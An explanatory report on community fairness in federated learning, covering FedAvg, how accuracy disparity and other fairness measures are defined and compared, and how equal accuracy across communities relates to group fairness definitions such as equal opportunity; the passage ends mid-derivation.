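# Community fairness in federated learning: equal accuracy across communities and how accuracy disparity is measured

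## What is federated learning, and who are its communities?

Federated learning lets many data holders train one machine-learning model together while each keeps its own data. The data holders, called clients, may be phones, hospitals or banks. They send model updates, rather than their records, to a central server that coordinates the training. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term with phones in mind. Everything a person types could improve a keyboard's word predictions, but it includes passwords and private messages that nobody should copy to a data centre. By 2019, according to the survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), Google was using federated learning in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard, and there were proposals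 to use it for drug discovery, reinsurance and health records.

Training produces a single global model for everyone, which can be accurate for most people but wrong unusually often for some. Community fairness requires the model to be equally accurate for every community it serves. Researchers in this field also use "fairness" in several other senses. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) lists seven notions, including rewarding clients in proportion to their contributions. Community fairness is closest to another of the seven, performance distribution fairness, which concerns how evenly a model's performance is spread across clients.

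### One round of training

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, its parameters, and training means adjusting them until the predictions improve. The standard federated method is federated averaging, or FedAvg, which McMahan and colleagues proposed in the same 2016 paper. One round goes like this:

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends each of them the current global model.
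2. Each chosen client trains that model on its own data. It works through its examples in small batches, and after each batch it shifts the parameters a little in the direction that reduces the error. It may go through all its data several times.
3. Each client sends its new parameters back to the server. The examples stay where they are.
4. The server averages the returned models, parameter by parameter, and gives more weight to clients with more data. The average becomes the global model for the next round.

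Suppose three hospitals with 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 patient records return values of 1.0, 2.0 and 4.0 for one parameter. Their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the new value is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.3 × 2.0 + 0.1 × 4.0 = 1.6. The server does the same for every other parameter, of which there may be millions.

McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging models works, using pairs of models that read handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average performed badly when the two models started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either model alone. FedAvg therefore starts every client from the same global model in each round. Letting clients do a lot of training between averages also reduces communication. On a word-prediction task with posts from a social network, FedAvg needed 35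 rounds to reach an accuracy that took 820 rounds when clients computed only one step per round.

In symbols, FedAvg tries to solve

$$\min_w f(w) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k F_k(w), \qquad p_k = \frac{n_k}{n}.$$

Here $w$ stands for the model's parameters, $K$ is the number of clients, and $k$ identifies one of them. Client $k$ holds $n_k$ examples, and all clients together hold $n$. $F_k(w)$ is the model's average loss on client $k$'s examples, and $p_k$ is client $k$'s weight in the total. The loss measures how wrong a prediction is. A common choice is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer, so the loss is about 0.01 if that probability was 99 per cent and about 4.6 if it was 1 per cent.

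Since $F_k(w)$ is the sum of the losses on the client's examples divided by $n_k$, multiplying it by $n_k/n$ cancels the $n_k$. Summing over clients then gives the average loss over all $n$ examples, as if the server had pooled them. Every example has equal weight, so a client's weight is proportional to its number of examples.

Other weightings are possible. Li, Sanjabi and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Resource Allocation in Federated Learning*, allow any non-negative weights that add up to one, and mention $n_k/n$ as the setting that matches ordinary training on the whole dataset. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, object to the $n_k/n$ weighting because it assumes that the pooled training data represents the people who will use the model. They imagine a system that learns mostly from owners of expensive phones, many of them software engineers, and then has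 to serve the general public, few of whom are engineers. Even when the assumption holds, the weighting can leave small communities worse off, for reasons that a later section explains.

### Clients whose data differ

In practice, clients' data differ. This is called heterogeneity, or "non-IID data" in the technical literature (data that are not independent and identically distributed). If every client held a random sample of the same population, there would be little reason to distinguish communities.

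Suppose several hospitals train a model together to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, and one is a children's hospital while another serves a retirement town. Their inputs differ because their patients' bodies differ, and perhaps their scanners do too. Their label frequencies may also differ, if pneumonia is more common among the X-rays at one hospital. The relationship between inputs and labels may differ as well, if radiologists at one hospital label a faint shadow "pneumonia" and those at the other label it "normal". Avent and colleagues also list differences in the amount of data, and expect real federated datasets to contain a mixture of all of these.

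Most researchers don't have access to a real network of hospitals or phones, so they split an ordinary dataset among simulated clients. McMahan and colleagues used a crude split. They sorted 60,000 images of digits by label, cut them into 200 blocks and gave each of 100 clients two blocks, so most clients had images of only two digits. The common method now is to draw each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over sets of proportions. If the draw is 70 per cent cats, 20 per cent dogs and 10 per cent birds, the researcher fills that client's dataset in those proportions.

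The skew parameter, usually written α, controls how uneven these mixes are, with smaller values making them more unequal. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (2019) explains that all clients get the same mix as α approaches infinity, while each client gets a single class as α approaches zero. Setting the mixes this way is still common. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), which concerns an efficient way to fine-tune large models, uses α = 0.5 as its case of severe heterogeneity.

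An experiment that uses such a split varies only the label frequencies, so it leaves out differences in scanners and radiologists' habits. The resulting clients also don't represent real communities. One client might simply have a disproportionate number of cat images. A model's poor accuracy on that client helps show how well the training method handles uneven labels, but gives very little information about which people a deployed model would fail.

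### A few hospitals or a billion phones

Federated learning has two settings. In "cross-silo" learning, a few institutions train a model together, typically between 2 and 100 by Avent and colleagues' count. In "cross-device" learning, the clients are phones or other devices, up to ten billion in principle, of which the server might use 50 to 5,000 in any one round. *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025), an interview study with people who work on cross-silo learning, reports that the best-known deployed systems are cross-device.

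Hospitals are nearly always reachable, and the server can identify each one. Phones typically join only when they are charging, idle and on free wi-fi. Five per cent or more can be expected to drop out during a round, and a given phone will probably help train a given model only once.

This affects who can count as a community. With a dozen hospitals, someone can measure the model's accuracy at each one and identify the hospital it serves worst. Ro, Chen and colleagues (2021) note in *Communication-Efficient Agnostic Federated Averaging* that a phone typically holds only a few hundred examples. Only a few of those remain for testing, so the measured accuracy varies by chance, and it makes more sense to treat a group of phones as a community than a single phone.

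### Who counts as a community

In this report, a community is any group of people for whom the model's accuracy is measured separately. Its members need not live in the same neighbourhood or know that they belong to the group.

In the simplest case, a community is a single client. Li and colleagues treat every device as its own community. *Post-Fair Federated Learning* (Duan, Tian and colleagues, 2024) considers a city where each neighbourhood has one health clinic, which is the client.

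A community can also be a cluster of clients. Mohri and colleagues recommend this when there are very many clients, and suggest grouping keyboard users by native language. Ro and colleagues call it a "client partition" and give geographic location as an example. They trained a Spanish keyboard model on millions of phones and reported its performance separately for regional varieties of Spanish, such as those of Argentina and the United States.

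A community can also be a demographic group whose members are spread across clients. For example, every hospital in a network has patients over 70, but some have more than others. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2022) study this kind of case in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, where a hospital may see few or no patients from some groups because of its location. Ro and colleagues use a related concept, the "data partition". The arithmetic is the same, but their examples divide one person's writing into messages, emails and documents, so theparts aren't groups of people.

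Whether we compare clients or demographic groups can determine whether we see an accuracy gap. Suppose two hospitals each have half their patients under 60 and half over, and a model is right for 90 per cent of the younger patients and 70 per cent of the older ones at both. Its accuracy is 80 per cent at each hospital, so the 20-point gap appears only when we compare age groups. Papadaki and colleagues prove more generally that training for the worst-served client also protects the worst-served demographic group only under special conditions, for example when each group has at least one client with data from that group alone.

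Three partitions recur in the experiments on community fairness:

- **Doctorates.** The Adult dataset comes from a census, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. Mohri and colleagues split its 32,561 training examples into 413 people with a doctorate and 32,148 without.
- **Route of admission.** Duan and colleagues divide diabetes patients by how they came to hospital (emergency room, a doctor's referral, transfer from a nursing facility and so on) and predict whether they will be back within 30 days. The paper speaks of seven communities but lists eight routes, so the exact grouping is unclear.
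- **Age band.** The same paper sorts skin images into five communities by the patient's age, from under 40 to over 70, and the model has to choose among seven diagnoses. People of unknown age go in with the over-70s.

Duan and colleagues also make each of these communities a client. That is convenient, but it is hard to think of an institution that holds records only of doctorate holders. Their experiments treat demographic categories as if they were separate clinics, so they do not test the harder case, in which each category's members are spread across several clinics.

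### Accuracy, and what an average can hide

Researchers judge a model on a test set, which consists of examples with known answers that they kept out of training. Whose examples it contains affects what the result means. When McMahan and colleagues trained a model on Shakespeare's plays, with each speaking role as a client, they tested it on later lines from the same roles. When they trained a model on social-network posts, they tested it on posts by authors who had taken no part in training, which comes closer to measuring how well the model will serve newcomers. Comparing communities requires enough test examples from each one.

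Accuracy is the share of test examples that the model gets right. It is written as the probability Pr(Ŷ = Y), where Y is the true answer and Ŷ is the model's prediction. The true positive rate is the share of people whose true answer is "yes" for whom the model also predicts "yes", written Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1).

A model's accuracy and its true positive rate can differ widely. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients will return to hospital within a month. A model flags 60 of them and wrongly flags 50 of the other 900. Its true positive rate is 60 per cent, but its accuracy is 91 per cent because it is right about 910 patients (60 + 850). A model that flags nobody would have an accuracy of 90 per cent and a true positive rate of zero.

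Accuracy also differs from loss, the quantity that training reduces. In Ro and colleagues' keyboard experiment, the ordinary FedAvg model had its highest loss on Argentine Spanish and its lowest on US Spanish. But its accuracy was higher for Argentina (11.9 per cent) than for the United States (10.5 per cent), so which users had the worse keyboard depends on the measure used. Both accuracies are low because the model has to guess the exact next word.

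The doctorate split shows how little a small community can weigh in an overall figure. Mohri and colleagues trained a model in the standard way, with every example counting equally, and its overall accuracy was 82.1 per cent. For people without a doctorate it was 82.24 per cent, and for people with one it was 69.61 per cent. Doctorate holders make up 1.27 per cent of the training data, and with those shares as weights the sum is

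0.9873 × 82.24 + 0.0127 × 69.61 ≈ 81.20 + 0.88 = 82.08.

The doctorate community contributes less than one percentage point to overall accuracy. If the model guessed at random for doctorate holders, its accuracy for them would fall to about 50 per cent, but overall accuracy would fall only from 82.1 to 81.8 per cent.

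## What does equal accuracy mean, and how is the gap calculated?

In the doctorate example, the model's accuracy was 82.24 per cent for one community and 69.61 per cent for the other. The difference, 12.63 percentage points or about 0.13, is the model's accuracy disparity (AD). Duan and colleagues use AD to measure how far a model falls short of community fairness. Other researchers use different measures, and the choice can change which of two models counts as fairer.

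### The definition

A model satisfies community fairness, as Duan and colleagues define it, if for every pair of communities $j$ and $k$

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid C = j) = \Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid C = k).$$

Here $C$ is the community a person belongs to, and the left-hand side is the probability that the model is right about someone from community $j$. If the equation holds for every pair of communities, knowing a patient's community doesn't help you predict whether the model will be right about them.

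The equation restricts only how often the model is right. The model can predict readmission for half the patients at one clinic and a tenth at another and still be fair in this sense if it is right equally often at both.

Few models will satisfy the equation exactly, so Duan and colleagues also give a version with a tolerance, $\delta$. Let $e_k$ be the error rate in community $k$ (one minus its accuracy) and $K$ the number of communities. The relaxed requirement is that for every $k$

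$$\left| e_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} e_c \right| \le \delta.$$

Each community's error rate must lie within $\delta$ of the average error rate. The average weights all communities equally, so a clinic with 100 patients counts as much as one with 10,000. A community's error rate can be above or below the average, so two communities can differ by as much as $2\delta$. If the average error rate is 0.15 and $\delta$ is 0.02, one community may have an error rate of 0.13 and another 0.17, a gap of twice $\delta$.

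AD measures the gap directly. With $a_c$ for the accuracy in community $c$,

$$\mathrm{AD} = \max_c a_c - \min_c a_c.$$

AD is zero exactly when all the accuracies are equal. Because AD is the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy, an AD of 0.05 means every pair of communities is within five percentage points. For models trained with ordinary FedAvg, Duan and colleagues report an AD of 0.14 on the doctorate split, 0.09 for diabetes patients grouped by route of admission, and 0.33 for skin images grouped by the patient's age.

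*Pursuing Overall Welfare in Federated Learning through Sequential Decision Making* (Hahn, Kim and Lee, 2024) uses the term "accuracy parity gap" for the same idea. For datasets with hundreds or thousands of clients, its reported gaps match the average accuracy of the best tenth of clients minus that of the worst tenth. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs divided among 9,343 clients, FedAvg's best tenth had an average accuracy of 100 per cent and its worst tenth 55.76 per cent, and the reported gap is 44.25 points. The gap between the single best and single worst client would be at least as large, and probably larger.

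### Where the idea came from

The equation is older than its use for communities. Researchers on fair machine learning had already proposed "accuracy parity" for groups defined by a protected attribute such as race or sex. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning*, list it as "equal accuracy" and write it as

$$\Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid A = 0) = \Pr(\hat{Y} = Y \mid A = 1),$$

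where $A$ records whether a person belongs to the protected group. Duan and colleagues' definition replaces $A$ with $C$ and allows more than two values. The mathematics is otherwise the same.

However, federated learning arrived at this definition indirectly. The two 2019 papers that introduced this kind of fairness to the field both used a requirement weaker than equality.

Mohri and colleagues proposed "good-intent fairness". A training method has this property if it tries to minimise the largest loss that the model incurs on any protected class. The model doesn't have to perform equally well on every class, so the method may widen the gap by improving the model for a well-served class, as long as it doesn't make the model worse for the worst-served one.

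Mohri and colleagues distinguish bias in the training procedure from bias in the training data, and acknowledge that good-intent fairness addresses only the first. An image recogniser trained mostly on faces of certain races is an example of the first. Their example of the second is a model that predicts salaries from records in which employers underpaid women regardless of their education. Equal accuracy can't correct bias in the data either. Accuracy measures agreement with the recorded answers, so a model that reproduces discriminatory records equally well for men and women has an AD of zero.

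Li and colleagues consider the whole distribution of accuracies instead of only the worst-served group. They call one model fairer than another if its test accuracy is more uniform across devices. The idea comes from wireless networks, where an operator who maximises total traffic may leave some users with a very poor connection. Li and colleagues treat the global model as a similar resource, shared among devices.

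This definition compares models and sets no threshold that a model must meet. Li and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to demand identical accuracy on every device, because data vary so much between devices. They describe their own notion as a relaxed form of accuracy parity, and aim for more uniform accuracy at roughly the same average. Hahn and colleagues also call strict parity too restrictive for federated learning, because clients don't always correspond to protected groups. Chen and colleagues' survey blurs this distinction by giving Li and colleagues' definition under the heading "accuracy parity", the name of the stricter requirement they rejected.

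Duan and colleagues cite Li and colleagues as the source of their notion of community fairness, but restore strict equality to the definition and make the tolerance optional. I think this definition is easier to defend for their communities than for phones.

Nobody can promise every phone user the same accuracy, because one may write in an unusual mix of languages. Seven groups of hospital patients, each with many people, are closer to the groups for which accuracy parity was designed. Even so, one group's outcomes may be harder to predict than another's, and a later section discusses whether equal accuracy is the right goal in that case.

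### Why accuracy and not the true positive rate?

Duan and colleagues require equal true positive rates across protected groups, a condition called equal opportunity, but equal accuracy across communities. They use accuracy for communities because it counts both the mistake of denying a resource to people who qualify for it, such as patients who are ill and need treatment, and the mistake of giving it to people who don't. The true positive rate covers only people who qualify, so a city that equalised it could still send a surplus to some neighbourhoods.

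An invented example shows the extent to which this argument holds. Three neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, 200 of whom are ill, and a model decides who gets a place in a treatment programme.

| Neighbourhood | Ill residents given a place | Healthy residents given a place | Total places | True positive rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 80 | 260 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 180 | 400 | 580 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
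| C | 120 | 20 | 140 | 0.60 | 0.90 |

The example of communities A and B supports Duan and colleagues. The two have equal true positive rates, even though B gets 580 places for 200 ill people. The surplus places do not affect the true positive rates, but the accuracies differ by 0.32.

The model makes 100 mistakes in A and 100 in C, so their accuracies are equal and the AD between them is zero. But A gets 60 more places than it has ill residents, and C gets 60 fewer. Switching to accuracy was supposed to prevent this kind of uneven allocation.

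The reason is that accuracy is a weighted average. If $\pi$ is the share of residents who are ill, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \times \text{true positive rate} + (1-\pi) \times \text{true negative rate},$$

where the true negative rate is the share of healthy residents whom the model correctly turns down. A low value of one rate can make up for a high value of the other. Accuracy counts wrongly granted places, as Duan and colleagues wanted, but it treats each of them as interchangeable with a wrongly refused one. A city that cared about both would have to compare the two rates separately.

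Their example of a hospital network doesn't settle the matter either. The network has equal numbers of clinics per person in town and country, but rural patients still feel short-changed because they must travel further. This shows how an equal count can hide an unequal service, but neither accuracy nor the true positive rate measures travel.

### Three models and nine numbers

Suppose five communities use one of three models. Model P has accuracies of 0.95, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.75. Model Q has 0.93, 0.93, 0.85, 0.77 and 0.77. Model R has 0.70 in every community. The table shows the common measures for all three models, with every community counted equally.

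| Measure | P | Q | R | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 | P and Q tie, R |
| AD | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0 | R, Q, P |
| Worst-community accuracy | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 | Q, P, R |
| Average minus worst | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0 | R, Q, P |
| Variance | 0.0040 | 0.0051 | 0 | R, P, Q |
| Standard deviation | 0.063 | 0.072 | 0 | R, P, Q |
| Jain's index | 0.9945 | 0.9930 | 1 | R, P, Q |
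| Gini coefficient | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0 | R, P, Q |
| Fair accuracy | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.800 | Q, P, R |

P and Q have the same average accuracy, but AD favours Q and variance favours P. AD looks only at the two ends, and Q's ends are closer together. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Three of P's communities sit exactly on the mean and contribute nothing, while four of Q's are 0.08 away from it:

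- For P, the variance is (0.10² + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.10²) / 5 = 0.0040.
- For Q, it is (0.08² + 0.08² + 0 + 0.08² + 0.08²) / 5 = 0.00512.

Which model is fairer depends on whether one large shortfall is worse than two moderate ones. Statistics can't answer that.

The two measures can rank models differently only when there are at least three communities. With two, as in the doctorate split, the standard deviation is always half of AD, so both measures give the same ranking. With many communities, the standard deviation can be far smaller than AD. If 998 clients have the average accuracy, one is 25 points above it and one is 25 points below, AD is 0.50 but the standard deviation is only about 0.011.

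Li and colleagues rely mainly on variance, which suits a network of many devices because a few extreme ones can't determine the result alone. On a vehicle-recognition task, they report a variance of 291 squared percentage points under ordinary training. The square root of this, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret, at about 17 percentage points. *FedGA* (2025) uses the standard deviation, alongside the Gini coefficient.

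The Gini coefficient comes from the study of wealth inequality. It is the average difference between pairs of clients, divided by twice the mean accuracy. Jain's index, which Li and colleagues mention as a standard measure in network engineering, also takes account of the mean:

$$J = \frac{\left(\sum_c a_c\right)^2}{K \sum_c a_c^2}.$$

Jain's index equals 1 when all the accuracies are the same and falls as they spread out. Li and colleagues also use a "cosine similarity" measure, whose square is Jain's index, and an entropy measure. The entropy measure treats each device's performance as a share of the total and is highest when the shares are equal.

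Because Jain's index divides by the mean, it depends on whether we calculate it from accuracies or error rates, even though the two contain the same information. For P, it is 0.994 from accuracies and 0.849 from error rates. AD and variance are the same either way. Similarly, Li and colleagues define fairness by test accuracy but state their mathematical results on uniformity in terms of each device's loss, and a result about the relative spread of losses doesn't automatically carry over to accuracies.

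Worst-community accuracy depends only on the lowest-scoring community, not on the spread across communities. It ranks R last because R's 0.70 is below the lowest accuracy of either other model. But it gives Q the same score as a model with 0.77 everywhere, even though Q is better for three communities and worse for none. When there are many clients, researchers often average the worst 10 per cent, so that the result doesn't depend on a single client with few test examples. In Li and colleagues' vehicle experiment, the average accuracy was 87.3 per cent, but the worst 10 per cent of devices had only 43.0 per cent.

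For some datasets, the gap gives the same information as the accuracy of the worst tenth of clients. In Hahn and colleagues' experiments on CelebA and a speech dataset, the best tenth had 100 per cent accuracy under every training method, so the gap was 100 minus the worst tenth's accuracy.

"Average minus worst" measures how far accuracy for the worst-served community falls below the average, so the result depends on which average is used. On the doctorate split, doctorate holders are 12.5 percentage points below the overall accuracy of 82.1 per cent, but only 6.3 points below the plain average of the two communities, which is 75.9 per cent. A reported gap is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher says which average it uses.

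### A score that mixes accuracy and equality

R wins on every measure of spread in the table, although every community would be better off with P or Q. Biswas, Kermarrec and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Decentralized Learning*, describe a more extreme case. A model that guesses at random among ten classes is right about 10 per cent of the time for everyone, so it has no gap at all. They study networks in which clients exchange models directly, without a server, and propose a score called "fair accuracy" to deal with such cases:

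$$\text{fair accuracy} = \lambda \times \text{mean accuracy} + (1-\lambda)(1 - \mathrm{AD}).$$

The mean is over clusters of clients, and the weight $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. Biswas and colleagues set it to 2/3, to favour accuracy slightly. For P, the score is 2/3 × 0.85 + 1/3 × 0.80 = 0.833. R gets 0.800 and comes last, as intended. But the ranking depends on the weight. With $\lambda$ at 1/2, R comes first with 0.850, ahead of Q with 0.845.

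The score has a less obvious problem. Most of Biswas and colleagues' experiments use two clusters. Write $b$ for the accuracy of the better-served cluster and $w$ for that of the other. With $\lambda = 2/3$,

$$\frac{2}{3}\cdot\frac{b+w}{2} + \frac{1}{3}(1 - b + w) = \frac{1 + 2w}{3}.$$

The better-served cluster's accuracy cancels out, so fair accuracy is worst-community accuracy on a different scale. In an image-recognition test with 30 clients in one cluster and 2 in the other, Biswas and colleagues' method reached 60.0 per cent accuracy for the small cluster. The formula gives (1 + 2 × 0.600) / 3 = 73.3 per cent, which matches the fair accuracy they report. The next-best method reached 52.6 per cent for the small cluster and had a fair accuracy of 68.4 per cent, which also matches the formula.

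A model that guesses at random among ten classes scores 0.40. A model with 90 per cent accuracy for one cluster and 10 per cent for the other also scores 0.40, even though it is far better for the first cluster and no worse for the second.

With more than two communities, the same weight can cause fair accuracy to fall when one community's accuracy improves. If P's best community rises from 0.95 to 1.00 and the others stay the same, mean accuracy increases to 0.86, but AD increases to 0.25 and fair accuracy falls from 0.833 to 0.823. To avoid this, $\lambda$ must be greater than $K/(K+1)$, which is 5/6 for five communities.

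Researchers have not settled on a single measure. *FairGFL* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) defines fairness across clients as consistent performance but does not specify how to measure consistency, giving variance and entropy as examples. Variance and AD can rank the same two models in opposite orders, so a claim that one method is "fairer" than another is incomplete without the measure used.

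### What AD ignores

AD does not depend on the accuracy of the communities between the best and the worst. If P's best community stays at 0.95 and its worst at 0.75, the other three could all be at 0.94, with one community far below the rest, or all at 0.76, with one far above. AD is 0.20 in both cases, but the average accuracy is 0.904 in the first and 0.796 in the second.

AD also doesn't account for how many people each community contains, so it doesn't show how many people a gap affects. Closing the 12.63-point gap for the 413 doctorate holders in the training data would mean about 52 more correct predictions. If doctorate holders made up half of the 32,561 people in the data, closing it would mean about 2,056 more, but AD would be the same. A supporter of community fairness may consider this a strength, because the overall average already gives small communities very little weight.

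The number of communities also affects AD. Dividing communities more finely can never reduce AD, because a community's accuracy is an average over its parts. If the worst-served community has an accuracy of 0.75, at least one of its parts must have an accuracy of 0.75 or less. Likewise, at least one part of the best-served community must have an accuracy equal to or higher than that of the whole community. An AD of 0.09 across seven groups of diabetes patients is therefore not directly comparable with an AD of 0.14 across two groups in a census, and the tasks also differ.

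Finally, AD does not reflect the level of accuracy. Accuracies of 0.99 and 0.89 give the same AD as 0.60 and 0.50, but the worse-served community's error rate is eleven times the other's in the first case and only 25% higher in the second.

The level of accuracy can also change which training method looks best. Hahn and colleagues compared six methods on predicting words in Reddit comments, with 817 clients. FedMGDA had the smallest gap between the best and worst tenths of clients, at 16.74 points, compared with 18.07 for their own method, AAggFF-D. But FedMGDA also had the lowest average accuracy, at 10.58 per cent against 12.95 for AAggFF-D. Its gap was smaller because its best tenth of clients had lower accuracy than AAggFF-D's (19.09 per cent against 22.81), and its worst tenth did worse too (2.35 per cent against 4.75). AAggFF-D did better on the Gini coefficient, which divides by the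 mean.

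## How does equal accuracy across communities differ from group fairness?

Group fairness compares people who differ in a protected attribute, such as race or sex, and it usually concerns particular kinds of mistake rather than overall accuracy. A model can satisfy group fairness and still be far less accurate for one community than for another, or be equally accurate across communities and still violate group fairness. Duan and colleagues want both kinds of fairness in a hospital network. Doctors' decisions shouldn't depend on a patient's race or sex, and every neighbourhood should have equal access to care.

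Papers use different names for the two ideas. Chen and colleagues call them "algorithmic fairness" and "client fairness". Cui, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Algorithmic Disparity and Performance Inconsistency in Federated Learning*, use "fairness" only for protected groups and call similar performance across clients "consistency".

### Three definitions of group fairness

For example, *FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) uses a version of the Adult census data in which about 11 per cent of women and 31 per cent of men earn more than 50,000 dollars a year. The protected attribute $A$ is sex.

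Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the model to make a positive prediction for the same share of each group:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1).$$

This formula doesn't use the true answers. A perfect model would predict a high income for 11 per cent of women and 31 per cent of men, and so would miss demographic parity by 20 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) make this objection in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, and add that a lender could accept qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other and still satisfy demographic parity, if the acceptance rates matched.

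They propose two alternatives. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=1).$$

A woman who earns more than 50,000 dollars must be as likely as a man who does to get the right prediction. The difference between the two sides is the equal opportunity difference (EOD), which appears below without its sign. Equalized odds is stricter, and requires

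$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=1) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

The case $y=1$ is equal opportunity. The case $y=0$ also requires equal false positive rates, so low-earning men and women must be equally likely to get a wrong "yes".

| Requirement | What must be equal | Among whom | Mistakes that count | Who is compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of positive predictions | Everyone | None directly | Protected groups |
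| Equal opportunity | Share of positive predictions | People whose true answer is "yes" | Missed positives | Protected groups |
| Equalized odds | Share of positive predictions | "Yes" and "no" cases separately | Missed positives and false alarms, separately | Protected groups |
| Community fairness | Share of correct predictions | Everyone | Missed positives and false alarms, added together | Communities |

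Equalized odds guarantees equal accuracy across groups only if positive cases are equally common in each group, although Hardt and colleagues write that it makes accuracy equally high in every group. Suppose a census model identifies 60 per cent of high earners and correctly classifies 95 per cent of everyone else, for both sexes. It satisfies equalized odds, but because 11 per cent of the women and 31 per cent of the men are high earners, its accuracy is 0.11 × 0.60 + 0.89 × 0.95 = 0.91 for women and 0.31 × 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.95 = 0.84 for men.

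Duan and colleagues use equal opportunity for protected groups, arguing that most legal standards require equal true positive rates and citing the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission as an example. This is debatable because the "80 per cent rule" in the legal literature, which Hardt and colleagues discuss, compares acceptance rates and so is closer to demographic parity.

The two kinds of fairness also need different data. A hospital can report its accuracy without recording patients' race, but it needs that information to calculate an EOD between racial groups. In Ezzeldin and colleagues' method, each client calculates its contribution to the overall EOD, and the server uses a cryptographic technique that reveals only the sum. A client with no high-earning women can't calculate its own EOD, but it can still measure its accuracy.

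### When each community is a protected group

If one community consists of all the women and another of all the men, community fairness is the same as accuracy parity between the sexes. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML* (2018) lists accuracy parity as "equality of accuracy", separately from statistical parity and equality of odds. Even when the communities are divided by sex, AD and EOD can give very different results.

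Suppose each community has 100 people, half of them ill, and a model predicts who is ill.

| Community | Ill, detected | Ill, missed | Healthy, cleared | Healthy, false alarm | Accuracy | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 30 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Men | 50 | 0 | 30 | 20 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The model makes 20 mistakes in each community, so AD is zero. But all the mistakes among women are missed illnesses and all those among men are false alarms, so the EOD is 0.40. The model also violates the other two group fairness definitions, because it predicts illness for 30 per cent of women and 70 per cent of men, and its false positive rate is 0 for women and 0.40 for men.

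Duan and colleagues tested a case close to this one by splitting the Adult data by sex into two communities, so AD was in effect the accuracy gap between men and women. A FedAvg model had accuracies of 0.784 and 0.929 on the two communities, an AD of 0.145. Its EOD was 0.320, more than twice as large.

The skin-image data show the opposite case, a large AD with a small EOD. The protected group is people over 60 and the communities are age bands, so both measures compare patients by age. But the EOD covers only one of the seven diagnoses, a skin cancer called basal cell carcinoma. Duan, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* that accuracy is a weighted average of the true positive rates for all seven. In one test with very uneven communities, FedAvg's accuracy ranged from 0.270 to 0.932, an AD of 0.662, while its EOD was only 0.076.

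### When each community contains several groups

Most communities include both men and women, and people of more than one race. Papadaki and colleagues analyse a simple case in which each group's data follow the same distribution at every client and only the proportions of the groups differ. A model that doesn't know which client a person belongs to is then equally accurate for a given group at every client.

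Suppose there are two groups, with accuracies $a_0$ and $a_1$, and let $s_c$ be the second group's share of community $c$. The community's accuracy is $a_0 + s_c(a_1 - a_0)$, so

$$\mathrm{AD} = |a_1 - a_0| \times (s_{\max} - s_{\min}),$$

where $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest shares in any community. AD is the accuracy gap between the groups, reduced according to how similar the communities' populations are.

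One of Ezzeldin and colleagues' datasets treats US states as clients, with the white share of the population ranging from 26 per cent in Hawaii to 96 per cent in Vermont. If a model were ten percentage points more accurate for white people than for everyone else, accuracy disparity (AD) across the states would be seven points. If every state had the same white share, AD would be zero, however large the accuracy gap between the groups.

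Communities can have unequal accuracy even though the groups fare equally well. This can happen when a group's data differ between clients, for example because the hospitals have different scanners. Suppose two clinics each see equal numbers of men and women, and half of each sex is ill. The model is right about 90 per cent of patients at one clinic and 60 per cent at the other, and these rates are the same for ill and healthy patients of each sex. The model meets all three definitions of group fairness, both at each clinic and overall, but AD is 0.30.

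### Fair in every community but unfair overall

In federated learning, group fairness can be global or local. Global fairness compares groups across everyone the model serves, and local fairness compares them within each client. Cui and colleagues argue for local fairness because each hospital will use the model on its own patients. Duan and colleagues (2025) call for both because a hospital network and each hospital in it have to be fair to all their patients.

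Neither version guarantees the other. In their 2024 paper, Duan and colleagues derive why a model that is fair in every community can be unfair overall. Local equal opportunity means that both groups have the same true positive rate in community $c$; call it $t_c$. A group's overall true positive rate is the average of these rates, weighted by where its qualified members live. ("Qualified" means that their true answer is "yes".) The difference between the two groups is therefore

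$$\mathrm{EOD} = \sum_c \big[\Pr(C=c \mid Y=1, A=0) - \Pr(C=c \mid Y=1, A=1)\big]\, t_c.$$

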